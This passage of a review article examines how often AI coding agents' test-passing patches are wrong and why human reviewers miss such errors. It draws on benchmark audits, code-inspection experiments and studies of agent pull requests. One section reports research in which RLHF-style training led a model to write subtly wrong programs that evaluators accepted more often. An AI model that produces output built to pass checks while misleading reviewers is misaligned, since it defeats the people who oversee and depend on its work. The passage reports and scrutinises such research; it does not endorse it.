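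METR used the human patches as a baseline. Developers had merged all 47 into the real projects, but the maintainers in the study accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's merge rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their automatic grader scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even on the adjusted figures, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' test-passing solutions.

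The maintainers rejected some patches that worked. They distinguished patches that failed to fix the issue or broke other code from patches with poor code quality, such as verbose code or a breach of the project's conventions. Only the first group can contain conceptual errors that the tests missed. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would once have failed the grader passed it, and maintainers rejected them only for quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 had considerably more quality problems than Anthropic's models.

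The 24 points therefore overstate the number of functional errors that maintainers noticed in passing patches. Maintainers may have missed others, because they could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and knew that each patch had passed the grader. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the study can't show how large the gap is for agents released since. Its data weakly suggest that merge rates were rising more slowly than grader scores, but that trend can't be distinguished from noise when only models that led the field at release are counted.

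### Stronger tests for the same patches

Another way to find wrong patches is to write better tests, which avoids counting poor style as an error. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) did this for all 500 tasks. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests. These solutions came from the 30 highest-scoring agents on the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

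The researchers built the tests mostly with GPT-5. The model read the issue, the official fix and its tests, and wrote further tests for unusual cases. It then revised any that depended on incidental details of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program traced which lines of code affect the fix or depend on it, and the model added tests for any of those lines that no test had yet run.

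In the second stage, the model wrote new patches that resembled the official fix but contained a subtle error and still passed the original tests. Three AI models voted on whether each patch was relevant to the issue and whether it behaved differently from the official fix. If a wrong patch passed the tests, the model wrote another test to reject it. If a patch that behaved like the official fix failed, the model relaxed the test that rejected it.

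Tests aimed at plausible wrong patches exposed wrong solutions in many more additional tasks than tests that extended coverage did. The initial tests exposed at least one wrong solution in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines not yet run raised that to 198, and adding the tests aimed at wrong patches raised it to 251. A faulty patch often runs the same lines as a correct one, so to catch it, a test has to check a result that differs between the two.

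One task asked for a change in how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to the database program PostgreSQL. The new method accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first, but the original test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five solutions left out the conversion and still passed the test. They would fail for anyone who had entered a password as a number.

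Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected solutions by hand. They attributed 47% to logic errors and 35% to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. The remaining 18% included wrong types and off-by-one errors. These are mostly faults in what the code does rather than how it is written, though the categories don't show how many came from a misunderstanding. Harder tasks did not have better tests. The stronger tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark.

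### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests that checked details specific to the official fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.78%. If they had excluded those tasks instead, the tests would have rejected 1,683 solutions, or about 15%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported the same problem in the original benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the description did not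 mention. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. The flawed tasks found in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

One of these tasks concerned pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before any test ran. Another task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in `nthroot_mod`, a mathematical function. The tests checked all three fixes, although the description covered only one of the bugs.

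Such tests can also make a pass misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`. The model's reasoning shows that it passed because it remembered the real fix from the release notes of a later version of Django.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Later in 2026, it audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of their tests are too strict, and others are so weak that an incomplete solution passes. According to the article, the strictness arises because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, in projects where people could discuss what they meant, not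 to judge every possible solution.

### When is a patch wrong?

These findings leave researchers without a fixed standard for calling a patch wrong. They can compare it with the tests, the official fix, the text of the request or a maintainer's judgement, but these often give different results. The reviewers in OpenAI's second audit also disagreed. Engineers classed 249 tasks as broken, and AI agents supervised by a researcher put the number at 200. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

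Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, ran into this problem when they needed labelled patches to test AI reviewers. They took 90 solutions to Django tasks, 60 of which had failed the SWE-ABS tests, and rechecked every label against written rules. Eleven labels changed. Eight "wrong" patches were relabelled correct, seven because the failing test checked something like the name of a helper function and one because the test itself was broken. Three "correct" patches were relabelled wrong because each failed on an input that the official fix handled but no test had tried.

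That left 55 wrong patches. An AI model then compared each failing test with the issue and judged that for 32 of the 55, the issue may not require the behaviour that the test checks. This was one model's opinion about one project, but it suggests that most of these "wrong" patches might be defensible readings of the issue. Similarly, the request in the password task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a strict reader would call the 25 solutions correct even though a user with a numeric password would call them broken.

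The share of passing patches that are wrong is therefore uncertain, and 19.78% is best read as the share that differ from the official fix in a way a test can detect. But a patch can satisfy the text of a request and still contain a conceptual error. If neither the request nor the repository explains how the shop bills, a test for calendar months in Tokyo time would be unfair to the agent by OpenAI's standard, and a benchmark's designers would be right to remove it, even though the shop's customer would still get the wrong total. Benchmarks that drop every test for an unstated requirement will miss many of the errors that matter most in practice, while those that keep such tests will count some reasonable code as wrong.

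## Why are these errors hard to see when reading a change?

When a conceptual error passes the compiler and the tests, a person has to find it in the diff. By then the tools have removed many of the crude mistakes that would have warned the reader. Explanations of why reviewers miss the remaining errors come from experiments on reading code, research on doctors and baggage screening, and programmers' arguments.

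### Information outside the diff

The term "delocalised" goes back to Soloway and colleagues, who used it for a programming plan whose code is scattered through a program. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000), in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, applied it to defects after an experiment on reading code. In the experiment, 41 computer science students at the University of Strathclyde had up to two hours to read about 200 lines of Java. The code extended a library lending system that the students had spent 12 weeks specifying and building. Each of the two versions of the code had ten faults, and students found between six and seven on average. *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) gives the full results.

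Finding nine of the 20 faults required information from outside the 200 lines, which the students could look up. For six of these nine, no more than half of the readers found the fault. One subtle fault appeared in both versions, and nobody found it in either. For nine of the 11 local faults, at least two thirds of the readers found the fault.

One of the delocalised faults was in a method meant to delete expired video reservations. It compared today's date with the whole reservation instead of the reservation's date. The compiler accepted this because Java's comparison takes any object, but the comparison returns false for anything that is not a date, so the method would never delete a reservation. To see the problem, a reader had to know how four other classes (the units that make up a Java program) worked, and half of the readers found it.

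The code for cancelling a reservation contained a misconception closer to the "last month" error. The specification said to compare only the year, month and day, but the library method also compared hours, minutes and seconds. The line looks correct to anyone who doesn't know both what the specification requires and what the method compares. Dunsmore estimates that following every such dependency could easily turn 200 lines of reading into 2,000.

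The students had never inspected code before, and the researchers identified delocalisation as a common feature only after seeing which faults were hard to find. In a second experiment, with 53 students, everyone who read the code in their own way missed the same three of the 23 faults, all of which were delocalised. But 79% found another delocalised fault, a call to the wrong date calculation, possibly because it conflicted with the written specification.

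Evidence from working developers is more mixed. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 developers, most of them professionals, to review three changes to an open-source text editor. Based on the average counts, the developers found about 35% of both delocalised and local faults in one of the two large changes, but 21% of the delocalised faults and 41% of the local ones in the other. The two changes contained only five delocalised faults, so a single unusual fault could account for the difference.

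The study also measured working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Developers with more working memory tended to find more delocalised faults (a correlation of 0.24), but the study found no such relationship for local faults. This fits the idea that a reader has to hold several pieces of the program in mind at once to find a delocalised fault. The size of the change mattered too. Developers found a pair of swapped arguments 76% of the time in a change that displayed 31 lines, but found a similar swap only 36% of the time in their first large review, which displayed 490 lines. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the larger change overloaded the developers or whether they put in less effort. Yang and colleagues report that AI reviewers also have more difficulty with faults that require reasoning beyond the nearby code.

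A reviewer of version three of the online shop's function would have to find the following information:

| What the reviewer needs to know | Where the answer is | What in the diff leads there |
|---|---|---|
| Whether `paid_at` is in UTC | The definition of an order, in another file | The field's name |
| Where the shop uses the total | The code that calls the function | The function's name |
| Which time zone the customer is in | The customer's record | Nothing |
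| What the shop means by "last month" | A billing policy or a colleague's memory | Only the words `last_month` |

The reviewer can answer the questions about `paid_at` and the calling code by searching the repository. But nothing in the function refers to the customer, and the name `last_month_total` suggests that somebody has already decided what "last month" means. The reviewer would have to suspect a problem before looking for a time zone or a billing policy. The Strathclyde students had access to all the information they needed, and the Java code named most of the classes they had to check. An unwritten business rule is probably harder to discover than anything in those experiments.

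### Missing code

Version three also lacks a line to convert payment times to the customer's time zone. A reader can question a line that looks odd, but they have to work out what the code should contain to notice that a line is missing. Diffs make this harder because they show only the changed lines and a little of the code around them. If an agent should have updated a second file but didn't, that file won't appear in the diff.

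In Dunsmore's second experiment, no more than 46% of readers found any given fault that consisted of missing code, whether they read in their own way or followed a systematic method. This is limited evidence that omissions are especially hard to find, because most of the other faults were hard to find too. Only four of the 23 faults were found by more than 46% of the students who read in their own way. The experiment also didn't compare omissions with otherwise similar faults.

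A medical study suggests that omissions may not be especially hard for people to notice. Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to check them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper about AI-written clinical notes, reports that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and outright errors. But physicians may have a good idea of what a message to a patient should include, while the reviewer of a new software feature often has no such template. It is therefore plausible that missing code is hard to see, but there is little evidence for it.

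### Clean code as a misleading cue

Before coding agents, a programmer who chose clear names, wrote accurate comments and explained the change had usually thought about it, and reviewers had reason to look harder at a messy change. Agents choose clear names and write confident explanations whether or not they have understood the task.

A made-up example shows how clean code can lose its value as a sign of correctness. Suppose that 20 of every 100 changes are wrong, whether people or an agent write them. If people write clean code in 90% of their correct changes and 45% of their wrong ones, then 72 correct changes and 9 wrong ones look clean, so a clean-looking change has an 11% chance of being wrong. If the agent writes clean code 95% of the time in both cases, 20% of its clean-looking changes are wrong, the same as for its changes overall. A reviewer who assumed the 11% rate for the agent's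 clean-looking changes would underestimate the risk by nearly half.

Programmers often describe this problem. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that polished code makes reviewers read less closely and so miss more faults. One practitioner it quotes wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". The proposition is part of a theory of how agents affect code review. To build the theory, the researchers collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and used language models to label passages from a sample of 3,100.

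In the theory, however, reviewers who distrust AI-written code read it more closely. One programmer compared such code to the work of a very confident but only moderately competent junior developer. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this scepticism can make up for the effect of polish, and that it grows when people see an agent's output vary from one run to the next.

They present this as a theory for others to test. The posts over-represent vocal early adopters, some come from companies with products to sell, and AI may have written some of them. The paper also cites studies that support the theory more directly, in which developers judged code by whether it was readable, looked plausible or passed its tests rather than by whether it was correct. AI reviewers may have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues describe some that trusted misleading descriptions and comments.

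### No author to ask

Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that writing code tests a programmer's understanding in a way that reviewing doesn't. A programmer who doesn't understand a program will usually fail to make a substantial change to it. But if an agent writes the change and the tests pass, a reviewer who wrongly believes they understand it can approve it, and nothing will reveal their misunderstanding.

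Spinellis connects this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. In the original study, researchers asked students to explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Spinellis thinks the illusion could well extend to algorithms and software designs, but he doesn't cite an experiment on code. The argument is reasonable, because each line of version three is easy to follow, and following them all may feel like understanding the whole function.

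A human author can also explain why they wrote the code as they did. If a reviewer asks a colleague why version three uses 30 days, the colleague may reply that they assumed the shop billed that way, which exposes the misunderstanding. An agent will answer too, but it may produce a justification after the fact. In the development history of Extractor, for example, the agent's explanations were less reliable than its reports of fact. Agarwal and colleagues propose that reviewers have to reconstruct the intent behind AI-written code, which makes them slower and less effective even when they try hard. This claim also comes from practitioners' writing.

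Reviewers often lack the reasoning behind changes written by other people also, as Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*. With agents, the reviewer is often the person who requested the change. In the public GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the pull request's author was the only human in the discussion for an average of 40% of a project's merged agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of those written by people. That person knows what they asked for, but a developer who passed on the manager's phrase "last month" without finding out what it meant would probably approve the agent's interpretation.

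### Automation bias

Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's wrong recommendations and to overlook problems it didn't flag. Spinellis cites research that found both mistakes in several high-stakes fields, and gives a duplicated routine and a missing error handler as examples of what a code reviewer might let through. A reviewer of version three might approve the 30 days because the agent chose them, or forget about time zones because neither the agent's summary nor an AI reviewer mentioned them.

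This research doesn't apply directly to code review. Someone who uses an automated warning system can typically check it against a separate source of information, such as an instrument or a patient, while a reviewer of agent code is judging the machine's own work. The closer parallel is a reviewer who reads a change less carefully because an AI reviewer has approved it.

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed most of the planted errors of both kinds, which is consistent with automation bias. But they might have missed just as many in messages drafted by a colleague. To separate automation bias from the ordinary difficulty of checking, researchers would have to show reviewers the same faulty code and vary only whether the reviewers believe an agent wrote it.

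### Rare errors

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe report that expert mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers when cancers were as rare as in ordinary screening, but 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common.

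The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data also missed fewer targets as targets became more common, but raised more false alarms. This suggests that people are more willing to report a target when they expect one.

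If code review works the same way, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve, but the number of errors that reach the product could still fall. To borrow the mammogram figures for illustration, suppose reviewers miss 12% of wrong changes when 20 in every 100 changes are wrong, and 30% when only 5 in 100 are wrong. The number of wrong changes that get through would then fall from 2.4 to 1.5 per 100.

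The effect may not carry over fully to code review. People looking for a tumour or a weapon know roughly what it looks like and decide quickly, whereas a code reviewer has to work out what a program does. Some misses in laboratory searches are hasty responses that people correct if they get the chance, and a code reviewer can reread a line as often as they like. Reviewers also find something to comment on in many changes, so they don't spend hours seeing nothing wrong. But the screening game suggests that the frequency of each particular item matters, so a reviewer who finds a badly named variable every day might still stop looking for rare billing errors.

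Neither the Strathclyde experiments nor the one with professional developers varied how common faults were, and all of them used code with far more faults than reviewers normally encounter. The first Strathclyde experiment had ten faults in about 200 lines. In the experiment with professional developers, one participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". Baum and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that researchers should study whether it matters. If the prevalence effect does apply to code, reviewers detect a smaller share of faults in everyday review than they did in these experiments.

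It can also be sensible to read less carefully when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models this for someone checking a financial summary. In its example, checking every line takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. A full check saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. In the paper's test, an AI reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common, but not in the way the model predicts. This is not direct evidence about people. To apply this reasoning, a code reviewer would need to know the agent's error rate and how much harm a missed error would do, which pull requests normally don't include.

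### Errors that some readers see at once

A conceptual error can be obvious to someone who knows the subject. In Dunsmore's first experiment, two of the delocalised faults conflicted with what the students knew about the library system. All of the readers found one, and 91% found the other. Someone who prepares the shop's invoices would probably notice the 30 days in version three immediately. So how hard an error is to see depends heavily on who reads the change, and a project's most experienced programmer may know less about billing than a colleague in accounts who never reviews code.

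People also write plausible code that is wrong. The two larger changes in Baum and colleagues' study already contained three faults introduced by the editor's developers before the researchers added any. Some of the faults in the first Strathclyde experiment were also unintentional mistakes by the course lecturer. The evidence that readers struggle with missing context comes from these human-written programs, so agents did not create the problem.

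Three problems are specific to AI-written code: tidy writing is no longer a sign of care, no author can explain the reasoning, and reviewers may trust a machine too much. The evidence for these problems is mostly argument, practitioners' reports and research from other fields. A programmer who had never dealt with the shop's invoices could write version three line for line, and the reviewer would see the same diff. None of these studies shows how much more often the reviewer would approve that diff if an agent had written it.

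## How many errors do human reviewers catch when it is measured?

To measure a detection rate, researchers need code whose faults they already know. They usually plant the faults themselves and count how many a reviewer reports. Most of these experiments use programs that people wrote, so they show how well reviewers did before coding agents existed.

### The baseline from human-written code

Reading code is a fairly good way to find faults. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987), Basili and Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in four small programs by reading the code and by two kinds of testing. The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing.

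Readers still miss many faults. The students at Strathclyde missed three or four in ten, and the developers in Baum and colleagues' study missed well over half of the faults in the larger changes. Security faults can be even harder to find. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, code that accepted input without checking that it was safe. Sixty of them (41%) could not find the problem even after being warned that it existed.

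No single figure can serve as a baseline, because the share of faults caught depends at least as much on the faults as on the reviewers. Reviewers may well miss half of the faults in AI-written code, since they often miss that many in code written by people. Giving them an AI-written review does not necessarily help. In an experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers found no more of the serious faults with an AI-written review than without one.

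### Programmers working with a coding agent

Researchers have run few experiments in which people try to find known faults in AI-written code, and most have used short functions instead of full pull requests. The most detailed is in *Looks Fine to Me* by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), who asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. Most participants rated their Python as intermediate. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it failed the checks that came with the task, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case.

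Those last two tasks contained what the researchers call silent defects, which resemble the conceptual errors that reach a reviewer. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, reopen the requirements and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

Participants repaired the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another, so a different choice of tasks could easily have produced a much higher or lower average.

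In the easiest task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could miss this error after rerunning the supplied example, or even after testing a cancelled charge, which at least concerns the billing rules. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance would not be zero.

The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks.

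| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked the code in some way beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects without this kind of targeted checking. The most common failure, in 23 tasks, was that they had no particular suspicion to test and did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In five other tasks, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

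Participants were also poor judges of their own success. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, they chose 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had repaired the defect. A team therefore couldn't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which changes need a second look. Dissanayake and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kaufman and colleagues (2026) with a similar result, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. (An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at that point.)

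Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they dealt with it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But the extra time doesn't show that slower review finds more errors, because someone who finds a defect then needs time to repair it.

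Programming skill seemed to matter more than practice with agents. Self-described beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

### What happens when reviewers expect errors

The participants in this experiment saw far more faulty code than a reviewer normally would, since the agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks. They didn't know this at the start. After three tasks, the researchers showed them their results, and many learned that code they had been confident about was wrong. The repair rate for silent defects then rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second.

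Participants were no more likely to check the code in the second round, but they recognised the defect more often. One said that the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". This fits the prevalence effect, but practice with the interface could also explain some of the improvement, because every participant did the rounds in the same order.

Any extra vigilance after a visible failure may wear off quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, and the repair rate was almost the same before any visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). The researchers treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers would be less likely to catch an agent's error after a run of correct changes.

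It is hard to say whether these people would do better or worse at work. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and more serious work would get more checking. But reviewers at work often face hundreds of lines rather than one function, and seldom have a complete list of requirements to check the code against. The experiment also didn't include human-written code for comparison, so it can't show that people miss more errors because an agent wrote the program.

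### Does an AI label change how people review?

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to one that could show this. The researchers gave 32 practitioners from 20 organisations the same code and varied only whether a label attributed parts of it to an AI tool. All of the code came from two open-source projects and was written by people before October 2021. The researchers added faults and poor style, then presented four files of about 77 lines each as pull requests. Participants had up to ten minutes for each file while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

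The label named a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Participants looked at labeled code for longer. For a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to read, the label added 5 seconds. For a more complex passage of 25 lines, it added 15 seconds, an increase of 60%.

Participants looked at the code for longer when it was labelled as AI-written, but their eye movements did not show that they read it more closely. People's eyes make short jumps when they read line by line and longer ones when they skim. The label made no detectable difference to the length of the jumps, even though many participants said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly. Participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which came only with the labelled version. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their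 review, and seven of them treated it as a statement of what the code had to do.

Khojah and colleagues did not score how many of the planted faults participants found, and they told participants so. Their experiment is therefore evidence that labeling code as AI-written doesn't make people ignore it, but not that the label helps or harms detection. An earlier study by Bertram and colleagues, which they cite, found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. This is some reason for concern, because the tests can contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

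The label also led twelve participants to apply different criteria to the AI code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be right and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One test manager expected more logical errors from people than from AI and gave the labelled code little attention unless there was time left. A developer with the opposite view said that AI code might pass the tests and linters "but still be logically wrong". In a real review, the test manager would be less likely to notice a conceptual error, even if the label made them look at the code for longer.

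### Judging programs against the clock

The best-known figures for how often people accept wrong AI-written programs come from an older paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether training a model to please human judges makes its mistakes harder to detect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form of training in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly.

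The researchers recruited ten computer science or electronic engineering students who had experience with Python. Each student saw a programming problem and a model's solution, and had ten minutes to decide whether the solution was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The model was a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, which is far weaker than today's coding agents.

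The students accepted 29.6% of the model's wrong programs before the training and 47.9% afterwards, an increase of 18.3 percentage points. Wen and colleagues call this the false positive rate, another name for the false acceptance rate. They compared only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise did not come from a change in which problems it failed. The share of programs that were correct barely changed, but the share that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points.

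The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The trained model wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the students thought of. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

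In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code behind the study and reported major bugs in the training setup. They corrected and repeated one experiment, which did not involve programming. A model had to answer questions about a long story and argue for its answer. The original setup had cut the stories so short that the model usually lacked the information needed to answer, and the system that scored its arguments was not given the story. With the full stories and a newer model, the answers became more accurate as the scores rose, the opposite of the original result.

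They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. They found that the setup cut off about 30% of the programming problems, so the model sometimes received only part of a problem. But they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the bugs explained most of the effect in programming. Wen and colleagues responded that cutting off long inputs is common in training.

The two acceptance rates still measure what ten students did with two sets of programs, but the cause of the increase is uncertain. The programming experiment showed that a model rewarded for passing a few easy tests can produce wrong programs that people accept more often. It is not known whether ordinary training on human feedback has the same effect, or one as large. The acceptance rate from before the disputed training may be more useful for estimating how many errors reviewers catch. Even then,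 students with ten minutes, a way to run the code and a financial incentive accepted three in ten of the wrong programs.

### Beginners who read the intended program

In *Looks Fine to Me*, the least experienced programmers repaired the fewest defects. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether beginners can tell what AI-written code does, a step that comes before repairing it. The 32 students they recruited had completed only one introductory course. In each of five tasks, a student read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. The student then read a version written by the model Code Llama and predicted what that code would actually return.

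Students predicted all three results the code was meant to produce in 59% of the 160 tasks, but they predicted all three results it actually produced in only 32.5%. Half of the tasks used faulty code, and students did significantly worse on those. One faulty function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. It did both, but then reversed the words again, which undid the first step.

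Twenty-nine of the 32 students at least once gave the same answer for the description and the code when the code returned something else. The researchers attribute this to automation bias, since they had reminded students that the code might contain bugs. The students seem to have worked out what the function was supposed to do and assumed that it did so.

Some of the failures have simpler explanations. More than half of the students mentioned Python features they had not learned, such as a compact notation for reversing a word. Sixteen said they had noticed that some code was wrong but couldn't work out its output. The study counts this as a failure, although noticing the error is the important part of a reviewer's job. The 32.5% therefore measures comprehension rather than detection. It also can't separate trust in AI from trust in code generally, because the students saw no programs written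 by people.

### How much agent code do people review in practice?

In an experiment, somebody always looks at the code, but on GitHub, often nobody does. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They found no recorded review for 61%. By their counts, a person helped review only about 16%, and AI alone reviewed the rest.

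This looks like neglect of agents' work, but the comparison with human-written changes in the same projects is much less dramatic.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the comparison | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Review by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these projects, people were about equally likely to review a change whether an agent or a person had written it. The 61% seems to reflect which projects use agents more than how reviewers treat agents' changes.

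Of the human comments on agents' pull requests, 26% were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. The remaining comments included remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so counting them is a poor way to measure how carefully anyone read the code.

Results also depend heavily on what researchers count as a review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 completed agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars and excluded only 1,249 for having no human comments. Agarwal and colleagues found that, averaged over projects, only about a quarter of agents' pull requests involved anyone other than the author. They warn that reasonable choices of method can make agents' work appear to get either the usual review or almost no independent review.

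### What a merge without revision means

In *What to Cut?*, a study from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) collected 1,664 merged agent pull requests from 197 Python projects. Of these, 75.6% had no revisions between submission and merge. This figure is incidental to the study's aim, which is to predict which functions developers will delete during review.

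By the time of the merge, developers had deleted 2.6% of the 12,343 functions that agents had added. Even in pull requests with revisions, the share was only 9.9%. GPT-4o had predicted that one of the deleted functions would survive because it was tidy and clearly named, but the project didn't need it.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 54.9% of merged pull requests written with Claude Code contained only the original commit. Most of the human-written pull requests in its comparison were also merged unrevised, and the two kinds did not differ statistically significantly in how often they needed revision.

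A change merged without revision may have been good, or nobody may have looked hard enough to find the problem. The rate of unrevised merges alone can't distinguish these cases, as the made-up example below shows. In both columns, developers merge 100 changes, and reviewers ask for revisions to 20% of the correct ones for reasons such as style. When a reviewer notices an error, the author fixes it before the merge.

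| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes submitted | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong changes that the reviewer notices | 7 | 13 |
| Correct changes revised anyway | 18 | 12 |
| Merged without revision | 75 | 75 |
| Errors that reach the product | 3 | 27 |

Both projects merge 75% of their changes without revision, close to the share in *What to Cut?*, but one lets through nine times as many errors as the other. Telling them apart would require knowing how many of the submitted changes were wrong.

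A developer may also have corrected the agent several times before opening the pull request, and those corrections do not appear in its history. In other cases, the change may be too simple to need revision. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that projects had already merged, which shows that a merge also depends on who reviews the change.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code. This is some evidence that people don't approve agents' code without checking it. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny, but they could also occur because an agent needs several attempts to do what a reviewer asks.

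### Faults that remain after the merge

Another way to judge review is to examine the code it let through. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) studied 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents had fixed bugs in Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a program that checks code for suspicious patterns, on each project before and after the merge and counted the new findings.

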